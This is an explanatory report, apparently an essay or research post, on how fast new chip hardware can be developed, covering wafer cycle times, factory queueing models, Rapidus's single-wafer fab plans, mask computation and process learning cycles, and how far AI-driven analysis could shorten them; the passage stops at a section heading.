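# How fast new computing hardware can be developed: wafer cycle times, yield learning and reliability qualification

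## The steps from a new device to a shipped chip, and what limits their speed

A computer chip consists of billions of tiny electronic devices, mainly transistors, which switch current on and off, and memory cells, which hold data. Factories build these devices on discs of silicon. Before anyone can rely on a new device, a manufacturer has to make it in quantity, get a large enough share of the chips to work, and show that they will last. For the most advanced technology, this takes several years. Some of that time goes into thinking (design, simulation, reading measurements and choosing the next experiment). The rest goes into making chips and waiting to see how they behave.

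The split matters because AI systems now do a growing share of technical thinking. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat hardware as the slow route to better AI because an improved AI model can return to research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements "typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". They give this as one reason to concentrate on software. This is a fair description of present practice, but it doesn't establish that hardware development has to be this slow. To test that, we can ask how much calendar time each step would still take if AI did all the thinking instantly.

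### Wafers, masks and process nodes

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across in modern factories. The factory builds many copies of the same circuit on it in a grid, then cuts them apart. Each piece is called a die. A finished chip is a die in a protective package, though some packages hold several dies. Wafers travel through the factory in groups of up to 25, called lots.

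Machines build the circuit on a wafer from the bottom up, one layer at a time. A plate called a mask carries the pattern for each layer. The machines lay a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project the mask's pattern onto the resist and etch away the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. They then clean and measure the wafer before starting the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. A second production line doubles the number of wafers a company can make, but the layers on each wafer must still be built in order.

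A process node is a named generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm or 2 nm. These lengths no longer measure any one part of the transistor. The node determines the manufacturing recipe and the rules a layout must follow. Most chip designers own no factory and use a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. As Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff explain in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (2023), designers have to choose the foundry and the node while they are still designing the chip, because the libraries of ready-made circuit blocks are specific to both.

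At tape-out, the designers hand the finished design to the foundry, which then makes the masks. Fixing a mistake before tape-out takes computing and engineers' time, but fixing one afterwards can require new masks and another pass through the factory.

### From the laboratory to volume production

A new device starts as a laboratory sample. Researchers make one transistor or a small array of memory cells and show that it switches or stores data as intended. They can pick the best of many samples and use equipment that would be far too slow for a factory. Singer, editor of the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, lists the material's composition, its thickness, the neighbouring layers, the deposition method and the heat treatment among the variables that an experimenter can adjust. Each one changes several of the material's properties at once.

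Process engineers then have to fit the device into a process flow, the sequence of steps that turns a bare wafer into working circuits. A material that worked well on its own may not survive the heat of a later step, or may contaminate a machine also used for other products. Ganesh Panaman, an executive at an industry supplier, argues in R&D World that this integration slows the move from laboratory to factory as much as validating the discovery does.

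Once the flow is in place, the factory makes test chips, which contain large memory arrays and many small measurement structures to help engineers find what goes wrong. Each round of making wafers, measuring them, finding the fault and choosing the next change is called a learning cycle. Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, starts low and rises over these cycles, a process called the yield ramp. Low yield raises costs and delays delivery, because a customer who needs a million working chips has to order more wafers, and the order takes longer to fill.

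Qualification is an agreed set of stress tests that a process or product must pass before volume shipment. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes it from bring-up and production test. Bring-up checks whether the design does what its makers intended, production test checks whether a particular chip has a defect, and reliability qualification shows how chips hold up under prolonged stress. A good result in one is no evidence for the others, so a chip that runs its software perfectly on the first day may still have months of testing ahead.

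Volume production is the last step, and it requires factory capacity. If existing factories are full, a new one takes three to four years to build before production can begin, according to Ning and colleagues.

These steps overlap. Customers start designing for a new process long before it is ready, and yield keeps rising after the first products ship. 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reports a rough timeline that C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the largest foundry, gave investors in January 2026. He said customers need two to three years, working closely with the foundry, to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, and then one or two more to qualify the chip and bring it to high-volume production.

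### New designs, new nodes and new devices

People discussing how fast hardware can be developed often confuse three kinds of project that differ greatly in size: designing a chip for an existing process, developing a new process node, and developing a new kind of device or material.

| Step | New design, existing process | New process node | New device or material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory device | No | Only if the node adopts a new device | Yes |
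| Full process flow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test chips | Few or none | Yes, over many rounds | Yes, over many rounds |
| Product tape-out, masks and wafers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yield ramp | Short, mostly for faults of the design | Yes | Yes |
| Qualification | The product | The process, then each product | The process and products, perhaps with unfamiliar ways of failing |
| Build-up of volume | Yes | Yes | Yes |

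OpenAI's Jalapeño, a recent chip for running AI models, was designed unusually quickly. TSMC makes it on its 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so it didn't require a new transistor or process. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and its partner Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own AI models had accelerated parts of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates that a design from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, but it also points to Broadcom's extensive reuse of logic from earlier chips. It is therefore unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. The design time also depends on when the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to tape-out because they begin with the hiring of the team.

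The time after tape-out has received less attention. OpenAI's announcement summarises the nine months as running "from design to production", but they ended at tape-out, before any chip existed. In June 2026 the company had engineering samples running in its laboratory, and in late August Shan and colleagues still expected some time to pass before OpenAI had more than samples. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to the middle of 2024. If the 16 months began then, tape-out fell around the autumn of 2025, roughly a year before even a limited deployment. That year is longer than the nine-month design period that drew the headlines, though it includes work on boards, racks and software as well as wafers.

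A new process node takes longer, and the foundry has to do most of the work before customers can sell anything. In 2024 TSMC was already setting up the baseline manufacturing process for a node it calls A14. It unveiled A14 in April 2025 and is aiming for volume production in 2028, about four years after the baseline work, not counting the research before 2024. Even a variant of an established node can be slow. TSMC announced N4X, a high-speed member of its 5 nm family, in 2021 and began volume production in 2024. Some of that gap may reflect when customers wanted the product rather than how long the engineering took.

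A new kind of device or material has to go through every step in the table. A new node can also introduce a new kind of device, so the two categories overlap. TSMC's 2 nm process, which entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, is the company's first to use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin stacked sheets of silicon. The channel is still silicon, though, and engineers would have less experience to draw on with a device that stores data or switches by some other physical effect. A chip design that took nine months is therefore weak evidence of how soon such a device could arrive.

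### Minimum time and five sources of delay

The minimum time of a step is the shortest time it can take, no matter how much analysis, labour or computing goes into it. Actual times are longer, often much longer, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

Physical processes cause some of the delay. If a furnace grows an oxide film at one nanometre a minute, a 60-nanometre film takes an hour, and better scheduling can't shorten that. Engineers might find a hotter recipe or a different material that grows faster, but that would change the process, so they would have to show that the chips still work.

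Queueing is another matter, since a waiting wafer undergoes no process at all. Ning and colleagues model the time an order spends at a foundry as

$$T_{\text{fab}} = \frac{N_{\text{ahead}}}{\mu} + \frac{N_{\text{order}}}{\mu} + L$$

where $N_{\text{ahead}}$ is the number of wafers already in line, $N_{\text{order}}$ the number the customer needs, $\mu$ the foundry's output of wafers per month on that node, and $L$ the time one lot takes from start to finish. They estimate output at 97,000 wafers a month for 5 nm. A backlog of 48,500 wafers then means a wait of half a month, and an order of 9,700 wafers adds about three days, while $L$ in their model is 20 weeks. For small orders $L$ dominates. The model treats it as a constant, but lots also wait between machines inside the factory, so $L$ is itself a mixture of processing and queueing and not a minimum time.

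Statistical delay arises because detecting rare failures requires many samples. If one chip in a thousand fails in its first year, a test of 100 chips has about a 90 percent chance of including no such chip. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 chips, and early in a yield ramp it may not have that many good ones. Prior knowledge of how the device fails can reduce the number needed, so better analysis might shorten this delay.

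Delay is economic when a faster route exists but costs more than it is worth to the firm. For example, a factory could keep enough spare machines that no wafer ever waited, but few owners would pay for them. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, concludes that graphics processors on existing nodes could probably get from tape-out to mass production faster if design firms spent more than currently makes economic sense. This is compatible with Wei's message to investors that "it is not money to help you to compete". Wei was talking about rivals trying to catch up at the leading edge, who would have to develop a process and win customers' designs for it, whereas Negele assumes the process already exists. Wei also has a commercial interest in people believing that TSMC's lead is hard to buy.

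Finally, some delay is institutional. A car maker may insist on a 1,000-hour stress test, which takes six weeks, even if the chip maker is confident after two. The two companies would have to agree to a shorter test, and that may require a long record of shorter tests that correctly predicted the full test's result.

Several of these limits can apply to a single step. In the 1,000-hour test, physics sets how fast chips age at the chosen temperature and voltage, statistics determines how many chips are needed, and the duration is a convention. The six weeks the test takes are therefore partly a physical limit and partly a convention.

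### What instant thinking would leave

If thinking took no time, the remaining development time could be calculated in two ways. One is to add up the minimum times for all the steps that must happen in sequence. The other is to assume that today's queues, budgets and customer requirements stay as they are. The second figure is larger, perhaps much larger, and a forecast should specify which one it means.

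Computation also continues after tape-out. Before making a mask, engineers compute how to distort its pattern so that the printed shape comes out right. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports speedups of up to 57 times for this computation, and warns that speeding up one part exposes another as the new bottleneck. Once the mask exists, the wafer still needs its exposures, etches and cleans. Wang likewise notes that comparable gains at NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys shortened mask computation without a corresponding gain in wafer processing.

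Better analysis can save factory time by making some trips through the factory unnecessary. Suppose a new process needs eight learning cycles in a row, each with twelve weeks of making and measuring wafers and two weeks of analysis. The programme takes 112 weeks. Instant analysis would cut that to 96 weeks. If the analysis were also good enough to halve the number of cycles, the programme would take 48 weeks, even though making and measuring wafers would still take twelve weeks per cycle.

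## Why a wafer takes months to make

Twelve weeks is a realistic time for making a wafer, but somewhat short for an advanced chip. In February 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, said wafers take about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, gives 120 days, or 17 weeks, as typical for a 2 nm process. Ishimaru, in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the abstract of a January 2024 talk, puts the time at "nearly six months". Both figures come from Rapidus, a young Japanese foundry that hopes to compete on speed, so it has some incentive to make its rivals look slow.

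Engineers usually compare factories by the number of days they take per mask layer, because a wafer goes through much the same sequence of machines for each layer. A common rule of thumb is 1.5 to 2 days. For a chip with 70 layers that gives

$$70 \times 1.5 = 105 \text{ days} \qquad \text{to} \qquad 70 \times 2 = 140 \text{ days}$$

or 15 to 20 weeks. Estimates of the pace differ. EmbeddedRelated cites Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, who said in 2017 that factories average 1 to 1.5 days and the best manage 0.8, but also a 2010 survey that found 2.5 days in factories using 300 mm wafers. The number of layers varies too. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50, and in 2017 engineers expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has since held the count down, because it can print in one exposure some patterns that used to need several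 masks. Seventy is therefore a round number for an advanced chip, and the true figure depends on the process.

### Where the days go

The cycle time of a lot has five parts:

$$T_{\text{cycle}} = T_{\text{process}} + T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{transport}} + T_{\text{inspection}} + T_{\text{rework}}$$

The first term, raw process time, is smaller than most people would guess. In *Durations of process steps?*, a thread on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, engineers replying to jms_embedded gave typical machine speeds. An exposure machine handles more than 250 wafers an hour, so a lot of 25 takes about six minutes, and seventy exposures take only about seven hours. Polishing machines handle 60 to 80 wafers an hour, so a lot takes roughly 20 to 25 minutes. Depositing a film one layer of atoms at a time is much slower, and the deepest etches in flash memory can take an hour per wafer. Many machines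 work in a vacuum, and moving wafers in and out through their airlocks can take longer than the process itself.

An advanced wafer can go through up to 1,400 process steps. Spread over 120 days, that is about two hours per step, although many steps need only minutes per wafer. Wafers spend most of the remaining time waiting. One engineer in the thread estimated that average cycle time is 2.5 to 3.5 times what a lot would need in an empty factory. If so, a lot that takes 120 days would need only 34 to 48 days in an empty factory, and it spends the other 72 to 86 days in queues. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a published measurement, but EmbeddedRelated also finds that wafers spend most of their time waiting in front of machines.

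The empty-factory figure presumably includes transport and inspection, because even a lone lot needs both. Overhead vehicles carry lots between machines in sealed boxes. If a lot makes 700 trips of ten minutes each, it spends almost five days travelling. Inspection machines check film thickness, pattern alignment and particle counts, usually on a few wafers from each lot while the rest wait.

Rework means repeating a step that went wrong. If a pattern is out of place, the factory can strip off the resist and print the pattern again, but it can't undo an etch. If 2 percent of exposures needed repeating, a lot with 70 layers would go through rework 1.4 times on average. Queues increase rework because some steps have to follow one another within a time limit. According to INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025), a lot that waits too long between these steps may need rework, and this happens more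 often when there are more lots in the factory.

### Little's law: how many wafers are in the factory

Little's law relates the number of unfinished wafers in a factory to its output and its cycle time:

$$\text{wafers in process} = \text{wafers finished per month} \times \text{cycle time in months}$$

A factory that finishes 20,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of four months holds 80,000 unfinished wafers. If it cut the cycle time to two months at the same output, it would hold 40,000. These figures follow from Little's law, which holds for any steady flow, regardless of the order in which the machines process the lots.

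Unfinished wafers tie up money. At $20,000 per finished wafer, the lower end of current prices for advanced nodes, 80,000 of them will become $1.6 billion worth of product. They are also at risk, because if a machine near the start of the process has a fault that shows up only in the final electrical test, four months of production may have gone through it before anyone notices.

Explaining why the cycle time is four months requires looking at how a queue forms in front of a single machine, because Little's law doesn't give the cause.

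### Kingman's approximation: why busy machines cause long queues

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in front of one machine when work arrives irregularly:

$$W \approx \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times t$$

Here $u$ is the machine's utilisation, the share of its available time that it is busy, and $t$ is the average time to process a lot. Irregularity in arrivals is measured by $c_a$, the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for processing times, including interruptions from breakdowns. If lots arrived at equal intervals and all took the same time to process, both ratios would be zero and no lot would wait.

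Suppose $t$ is one hour and $c_a$ and $c_s$ both equal 1. At 80 percent utilisation, the factor $u/(1-u)$ is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the average wait is four hours. At 90 percent it is nine hours, and at 95 percent it is 19. Raising utilisation from 80 to 95 percent increases the machine's output by less than a fifth but makes the wait almost five times as long.

The factor $u/(1-u)$ is the number of hours a machine at utilisation $u$ needs to catch up after a one-hour breakdown. During the stoppage, lots needing $u$ hours of work pile up. After the repair, more lots keep arriving, so the machine has only $1-u$ of each hour to spare for the backlog. Catching up takes four hours at 80 percent utilisation and 19 at 95 percent.

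Work moves very unevenly through wafer factories. Each lot returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so lots at very different stages queue for the same machines. The machines also need frequent attention. One participant in jms_embedded's thread wrote that the trouble is less often a breakdown than a minor fault that still requires someone to intervene.

Factories reduce the waiting by letting several identical machines share one queue. With five machines, a standard extension of Kingman's formula lowers the factor from 4 to about 0.6 at 80 percent utilisation, and from 19 to about 3.5 at 95 percent. This only works if every machine is qualified for the step, so INFICON, which sells scheduling software to factories, advises equipment makers to make it easier to qualify more machines for a recipe. It also suggests that two slow machines may sometimes serve a factory better than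 one fast one.

### Cycle time as an economic choice

A factory can shorten its cycle time at once by starting fewer wafers, but it then earns less from the same machines. INFICON gives a typical planning margin of 15 percent of a machine's available time when the factory has some duplicates of that machine. In one of its examples, a factory with highly variable operations can load its bottleneck to only about 80 percent of capacity if its average cycle time is to be three times the minimum.

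We can use that example for a rough calculation. If we treat the whole factory as a single queue with 40 days of processing and an irregularity term of 0.5, the formula gives these results.

| Utilisation | Output compared with 80% utilisation | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% lower | 70 days |
| 80% | Same | 120 days |
| 90% | 12.5% higher | 220 days |

These numbers are only an illustration, because a real factory has hundreds of queues and most of its machines are less busy than the bottleneck. But they show why an owner might accept a four-month cycle. Saving 50 days would cut output by a quarter, in a factory where a single EUV machine costs well over $100 million. One engineer in the forum thread said the first rule of running a factory is to keep the lithography machines supplied at all times, because the money is in those machines.

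The best balance depends on the product. Another participant noted that a maker of simple diodes may not mind long queues, whereas a foundry has to respond to its customers. A factory with low yield also gains from shorter cycles, because its engineers find out sooner whether a change has worked. The same participant, who had studied the economics of cycle time for an industry consortium in the late 1990s, said a factory can calculate which cycle time produces the most good dies.

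### Hot lots and what they cost the others

A factory can also speed up a few lots by letting them go first at every machine, without slowing its output much. One participant in the thread said his company had recently paid TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get a 5 nm lot ten days sooner. He said the fee was less than 20 percent of the cost of the masks and less than 5 percent of the one-off cost of developing the chip. It could be worth paying if the company would otherwise break a promise to an important customer.

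Hot lots are expensive because they make other lots wait longer. Priority changes which lots wait, but it doesn't add machine capacity. Suppose an average lot waits 80 days, and the factory lets 5 percent of lots through with almost no waiting. The others then wait about 84 days. If 20 percent of lots were hot, the rest would wait 100 days, and if every lot were hot, none would have priority. The actual delay is somewhat longer, because operators may keep a machine idle for a hot lot that is about to arrive, or run a furnace half empty. This is why foundries sell only a few hot-lot slots a month.

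Developing a new process takes far fewer wafers than volume production, so a company that cares enough about speed can give its test wafers priority. A well-funded development programme can therefore wait much less than the four months an ordinary lot takes.

### Rapidus and the all-single-wafer factory

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to process every lot quickly. *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports that the Japanese government has allocated more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion) to the company. In August 2025, Rapidus said it would cut the cycle time of a 2 nm wafer from the usual 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots.

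Its method is to process wafers one at a time. Exposure machines already work this way in most factories, but furnaces and some cleaning baths take 100 wafers or more at once. Batches make good use of a slow machine because a five-hour furnace run with 100 wafers takes three minutes per wafer. But a lot of 25 may wait until three more lots need the same recipe, and then all four arrive together at the next machine, which raises $c_a$ there. In *Single-wafer/mini-batch approach for fast cycle time in advanced 300-mm fab*, Bonnin, Mercier and colleagues (2003) identified waiting for batches as one of the main causes of long cycle times.

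Smaller lots also shorten the cycle time. When a machine processes wafers one at a time, each wafer has to wait for the rest of its lot before moving on, which means 24 others in a lot of 25 but only 12 in a lot of 13. Even the 34 to 48 days that a lot would need in an empty factory therefore include a good deal of waiting by individual wafers.

In a simulation shown in the slides for Ishimaru's 2024 talk, switching entirely to single-wafer machines cuts cycle time by 40 percent, and also reducing the lots to 13 wafers brings the total cut to 60 percent. That would shorten 120 days to 48, close to the 50 days that Rapidus promises. The simulation comes from *A new fab concept in the 300 mm wafer era* (Koike, 2000), which is much older than Rapidus. Atsuyoshi Koike, now the chief executive of Rapidus, was then at Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture of Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC.

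Trecenti built such a factory and began volume production in 2001. Its normal pace was one day per mask layer, and its record was 5.8 days for a 25-layer device, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* Nishihara, Sasabe and Koike (2003) reported a cycle time of 0.25 days per layer on a 180 nm logic process, with high yield. These results make it harder to dismiss the Rapidus plan as marketing. But at Trecenti's normal pace, a 70-layer wafer would take 70 days. To reach 50 days, Rapidus has to average 0.71 days per layer on a far more difficult process with a full factory. When Trecenti claimed in Semiconductor Digest that its processing took a half to a third as long as at other foundries, it was making 7,000 wafers a month, well short of the 40,000 it planned to reach.

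The 15-day target for hot lots is even harder to meet because it is less than half of the 34 to 48 days that an ordinary lot would need in an empty factory. Rapidus can't reach it by removing queues alone and must also speed up the processing. Nishihara and colleagues had to do this at Trecenti, where they developed new equipment and chemicals and redesigned the process to eliminate long steps. If a film takes 30 minutes to grow in a single-wafer chamber, a lot of 25 occupies that chamber for 12.5 hours, and the factory needs either a faster recipe or many more chambers. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that some single-wafer machines have lower throughput and cost more, and that the method could lengthen production cycles.

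Koike told the Hot Chips conference in August 2025 that Rapidus had measured working 2 nm transistors 12 days after the first lot entered the factory, according to Converge Digest. A test transistor needs far fewer layers than a finished chip, so this doesn't confirm either the 15 days or the 50. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* still describes the company's aim of halving total turnaround time as a target not yet supported by test data. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Rapidus had EUV lithography running and a prototype transistor, but no customer had committed to buying in volume.

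In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor chip. Each cell needs several transistors with closely matched electrical properties, and an advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of cells, so tiny variations in manufacturing can make some cells lose data. People interviewed by Bloomberg said the company needed working SRAM by the summer to stay on schedule and is now at least several months behind (金融界, *日本2nm，悬了！*, 2026). Rapidus replied that its development work is confidential and that it still intends to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). On 3 December Nikkei Asia reported that Rapidus would now start with standard chips and make high-end AI chips in fiscal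 2028 or later (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). The company attributed this change to growing customer demands, which have slowed work on the more complex of its two design kits.

About 16 months passed between the first lot and Bloomberg's report. In that time, a factory running one lot after another could have finished about ten lots with a 50-day cycle time, or four with a 120-day cycle time. If the report is accurate, either Rapidus has not reached its target speed or the extra lots have not been enough to solve the problem. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company hasn't published cycle times for complete wafers. A fast factory shortens the wait for each result, but the engineers still have to work out what to change.

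### Mask preparation

A new design needs masks before its wafers can start, and making them includes computing the distorted patterns that will print in the right shape. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* attributes the 57-fold speedup to two changes. Moving the calculation from ordinary processors to graphics processors made it 34 times faster on average. An AI model that predicts a nearly correct starting mask then halved the rounds of correction, making the calculation another 1.7 times faster. Simulating the optics often takes half the running time, so speeding up that step alone would at most double the overall speed.

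Suppose this computation takes two weeks for a new chip. At 57 times the speed, it would take about six hours. If the wafers then spend 120 days in the factory, the total falls from 134 days to just over 120, a saving of about 10 percent. In practice the saving may be smaller, because the factory can start on the first layers while engineers are still preparing masks for the later ones. After the computation, a machine still has to write each pattern onto a mask with electron beams, and other machines have to inspect and repair the mask. A wafer lot that tests a change of temperature or gas flow can usually reuse the existing masks, so it gains no time from the faster computation.

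A company may also use the speedup for something other than saving time. The paper's cost comparison assumes a fixed workload of 30 layers a day, with power consumption falling from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts. Engineers can instead use the speedup to make more careful calculations. Correcting for small errors of focus as well reduced the speedup from 57 to 24 times, but in tests on real wafers the patterns tolerated a 35 percent wider range of focus. This could save more calendar time than the faster computation does if it spares a development team a production run with a faulty mask.

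### What AI scheduling and maintenance can save

AI can help a factory decide which lot each machine should process next and predict when a machine will need maintenance. People sometimes quote a 3 to 5 percent gain in equipment throughput (the number of wafers processed per month) from such systems. That range is hard to trace to measurements from any particular factory, so it is best treated as an assumption. A gain in throughput is also different from a shorter cycle time.

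If AI raises the throughput of a bottleneck machine running at 95 percent utilisation by 4 percent, and the factory starts the same number of wafers, utilisation falls to about 91 percent. By Kingman's formula, the wait at that machine then falls by nearly half. At an initial utilisation of 85 percent, it falls by about a quarter. If the factory instead starts 4 percent more wafers, utilisation returns to its original level and almost all of the time saving disappears. An owner with customers waiting will probably choose the extra wafers, which raises throughput by 4 percent with hardly any change in cycle time.

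Reducing irregularity could matter more. In the earlier illustration, with 40 days of processing and a bottleneck at 80 percent utilization, halving the irregularity term would cut the cycle time from 120 days to 80. The factory could instead keep the 120-day cycle time and start about 11 percent more wafers. INFICON describes this second option as a financial reason to work on cycle time, so customers may wait as long as before even if an AI scheduler is very successful.

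How far AI can reduce irregularity is uncertain. A good scheduler can avoid sending several lots to the same machine at once, and one participant in jms_embedded's thread thought that modern scheduling software should easily beat a cycle time of 2.5 times the minimum as long as no important machine is down. But some machines will go down during the two months a lot can spend in the factory. Predictive maintenance addresses this more directly. It might also avoid some unnecessary servicing, which matters because, as one of INFICON's readers wrote, planned maintenance quite often turns into an unplanned stoppage.

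Published results tend to cover things other than cycle time. INFICON's account of its software at Wolfspeed, an American chip maker, mentions better data, smoother logistics and fewer handling errors, but gives no figure for cycle time. It is reasonable to expect AI to shorten queues somewhat. A factory could already make its queues much shorter by running its machines less intensively, but it would get less output from them.

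### What remains when no lot waits

Dividing the rule of thumb's 105 to 140 days by the same ratio of 2.5 to 3.5 gives 30 to 56 days if no lot waits for another. A typical 120-day wafer would take 34 to 48 days. This is about the best that perfect scheduling could achieve with conventional machines and lots of 25 wafers. Going lower requires smaller lots and faster process steps, and the main evidence for this comes from Trecenti.

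| Case | Days per layer | Time for 70 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 1.5 to 2 | 105 to 140 days |
| Trecenti, normal pace | 1.0 | 70 days |
| Best factories in 2017, according to Leachman | 0.8 | 56 days |
| Rapidus, target for ordinary lots | 0.71 | 50 days |
| Conventional 120-day wafer without queues | 0.49 to 0.69 | 34 to 48 days |
| Trecenti, fastest published pace | 0.23 to 0.25 | 16 to 18 days |
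| Rapidus, target for hot lots | 0.21 | 15 days |

The figure of 16 to 18 days is extrapolated from a 180 nm process to a modern one. A layer on a 2 nm chip needs more steps, and some are slower, so three weeks or more may be realistic even in a factory built for speed. A reasonable estimate of the minimum is therefore five to seven weeks with the equipment most factories have now, and perhaps two to four weeks with equipment and recipes designed for short cycles. Instant analysis would shorten these times only if it led to faster recipes.

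## Learning cycles in process development, and how AI could reduce their number

A faster factory shortens every trip that a test wafer makes through it. A development team can also save time by making fewer trips. Development time is roughly

$$T_{\text{development}} = N \times (T_{\text{fabrication}} + T_{\text{measurement}} + T_{\text{analysis}} + T_{\text{decision}})$$

where $N$ is the number of learning cycles that have to follow one another.

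AI can directly shorten analysis, decisions and any part of measurement that consists of computing. In the earlier example of eight 14-week cycles, instant analysis saved 16 of the 112 weeks. Dropping two cycles would save 28. Spending longer on analysis can also shorten the programme if it reduces the number of cycles. If two extra weeks of analysis per cycle cut the number of cycles from eight to six, the programme would take 96 weeks, the same as eight cycles with instant analysis.

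Cycles are much shorter when engineers develop a single step in a laboratory, but thinking still takes up a small part of them. In *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, Gottscho (2024) gives times for checking the shape of a deep etched hole with an electron microscope. Preparing the sample takes half an hour, collecting the images 12 to 120 hours and processing them 1 to 24 hours. Instant image processing would therefore save 7 percent of the measurement time at the low end and 17 percent at the high end. Gottscho was an adviser at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, and in his slides he gives a target of making the cycle a hundred times shorter by measuring the hole in real time. If running each recipe still takes half a day, as he estimates, the whole cycle would become only about two to thirteen times shorter.

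### Getting more from each cycle

The simplest way to learn more from a cycle is to split the lot into groups and vary one step between them. A team might etch five groups of five wafers for different lengths of time and treat all 25 alike at every other step, so any difference in the results probably comes from the etch. Chance variation limits how finely a lot can be split. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.3$ points, and a real improvement of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 13-wafer lots in the Rapidus plan would leave fewer wafers to split.

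Engineers can learn more from the same number of wafers by changing several settings at once in a planned pattern. Suppose they want to test one change each to temperature, pressure and gas flow. If they change one setting at a time, they need a baseline and three variants, which takes 24 wafers at six each. Running all eight combinations with three wafers each also takes 24, but lets them compare 12 wafers with 12 for every setting, instead of six with six. This reduces the standard error from 1.2 to 0.8 points. Changing one setting at a time would take 48 wafers to match that, and it wouldn't show whether a higher temperature helps only at low pressure. The number of combinations doubles with each extra setting and reaches 2,048 for eleven, so engineers usually run a fraction of them and accept that they can't tell some joint effects apart.

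Test structures let engineers distinguish faults that would look the same in a finished circuit. A chain of a thousand contacts conducts only if every contact is good, and current flows between two interlocking metal combs only if a defect connects them. Engineers can measure many of these structures after the first wiring layer, weeks before the wafer is finished.

A short loop goes further and leaves out most of the process. To test a new way of making wires, a team can start with blank wafers and build only two or three layers. At 1.5 to 2 days per layer, three layers take less than a week, so the team could run more than 20 loops in the time one 70-layer wafer takes. But the blank wafers have no transistors under the wires, and the wires never go through the heat of the later steps. The team therefore still has to confirm the results on complete wafers.

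Teams can also start new lots before the old ones finish. If they start one every week and each takes twelve weeks, results arrive weekly after the first twelve weeks, but engineers must choose the settings for the first twelve lots before seeing any results. Engineers gain flexibility by holding some wafers partway through the process. If a fault turns up in layer 60, wafers held after layer 59 need only eleven more layers, or about 16 to 22 days, to test a fix.

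### Faults that hide other faults

None of these methods removes the need for serial cycles, because engineers can't detect some faults until they have fixed others. Suppose the etch for the contacts stops short, so no current reaches the transistors. Once engineers correct the etch, current flows and they find that the transistors leak. After they fix the leak, the memory cells work for the first time, but some lose data. Running fifty lots in parallel in the first cycle would not have revealed the memory fault, because all fifty would have had the same contact fault.

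A simple model shows what AI can and can't do about this. Suppose $d$ faults hide one behind another, each proposed fix has a chance $p$ of working, and the team tries $k$ different fixes in each cycle. If the fixes succeed or fail independently, the expected number of cycles is

$$N = \frac{d}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

For six faults, this gives the following results.

| Chance that a proposed fix works | Cycles with one fix at a time | Cycles with five fixes at a time |
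|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 10 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 6.0 |

If AI doubles a fix's chance of success from 30 to 60 percent, a team that tries one fix per cycle needs half as many cycles, while a team that tries five per cycle saves only about one cycle in seven. Real teams probably fall between the two columns, because engineers' ideas tend to rest on the same assumptions and fail together.

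The number of cycles in the table never falls below six, however good the fixes are. To use fewer, the team has to work on a fault before it would normally show up. If someone predicts that the transistors will leak once the contacts work, the team can combine five possible fixes for the contacts with five for the leak and run all 25 combinations in a single lot. A test structure that reaches the transistors by another route could also reveal the leak before the contacts work. AI could save the most calendar time by predicting such faults, but most published experiments have tested an easier task, finding good settings for one process step.

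### An etching contest between engineers and algorithms

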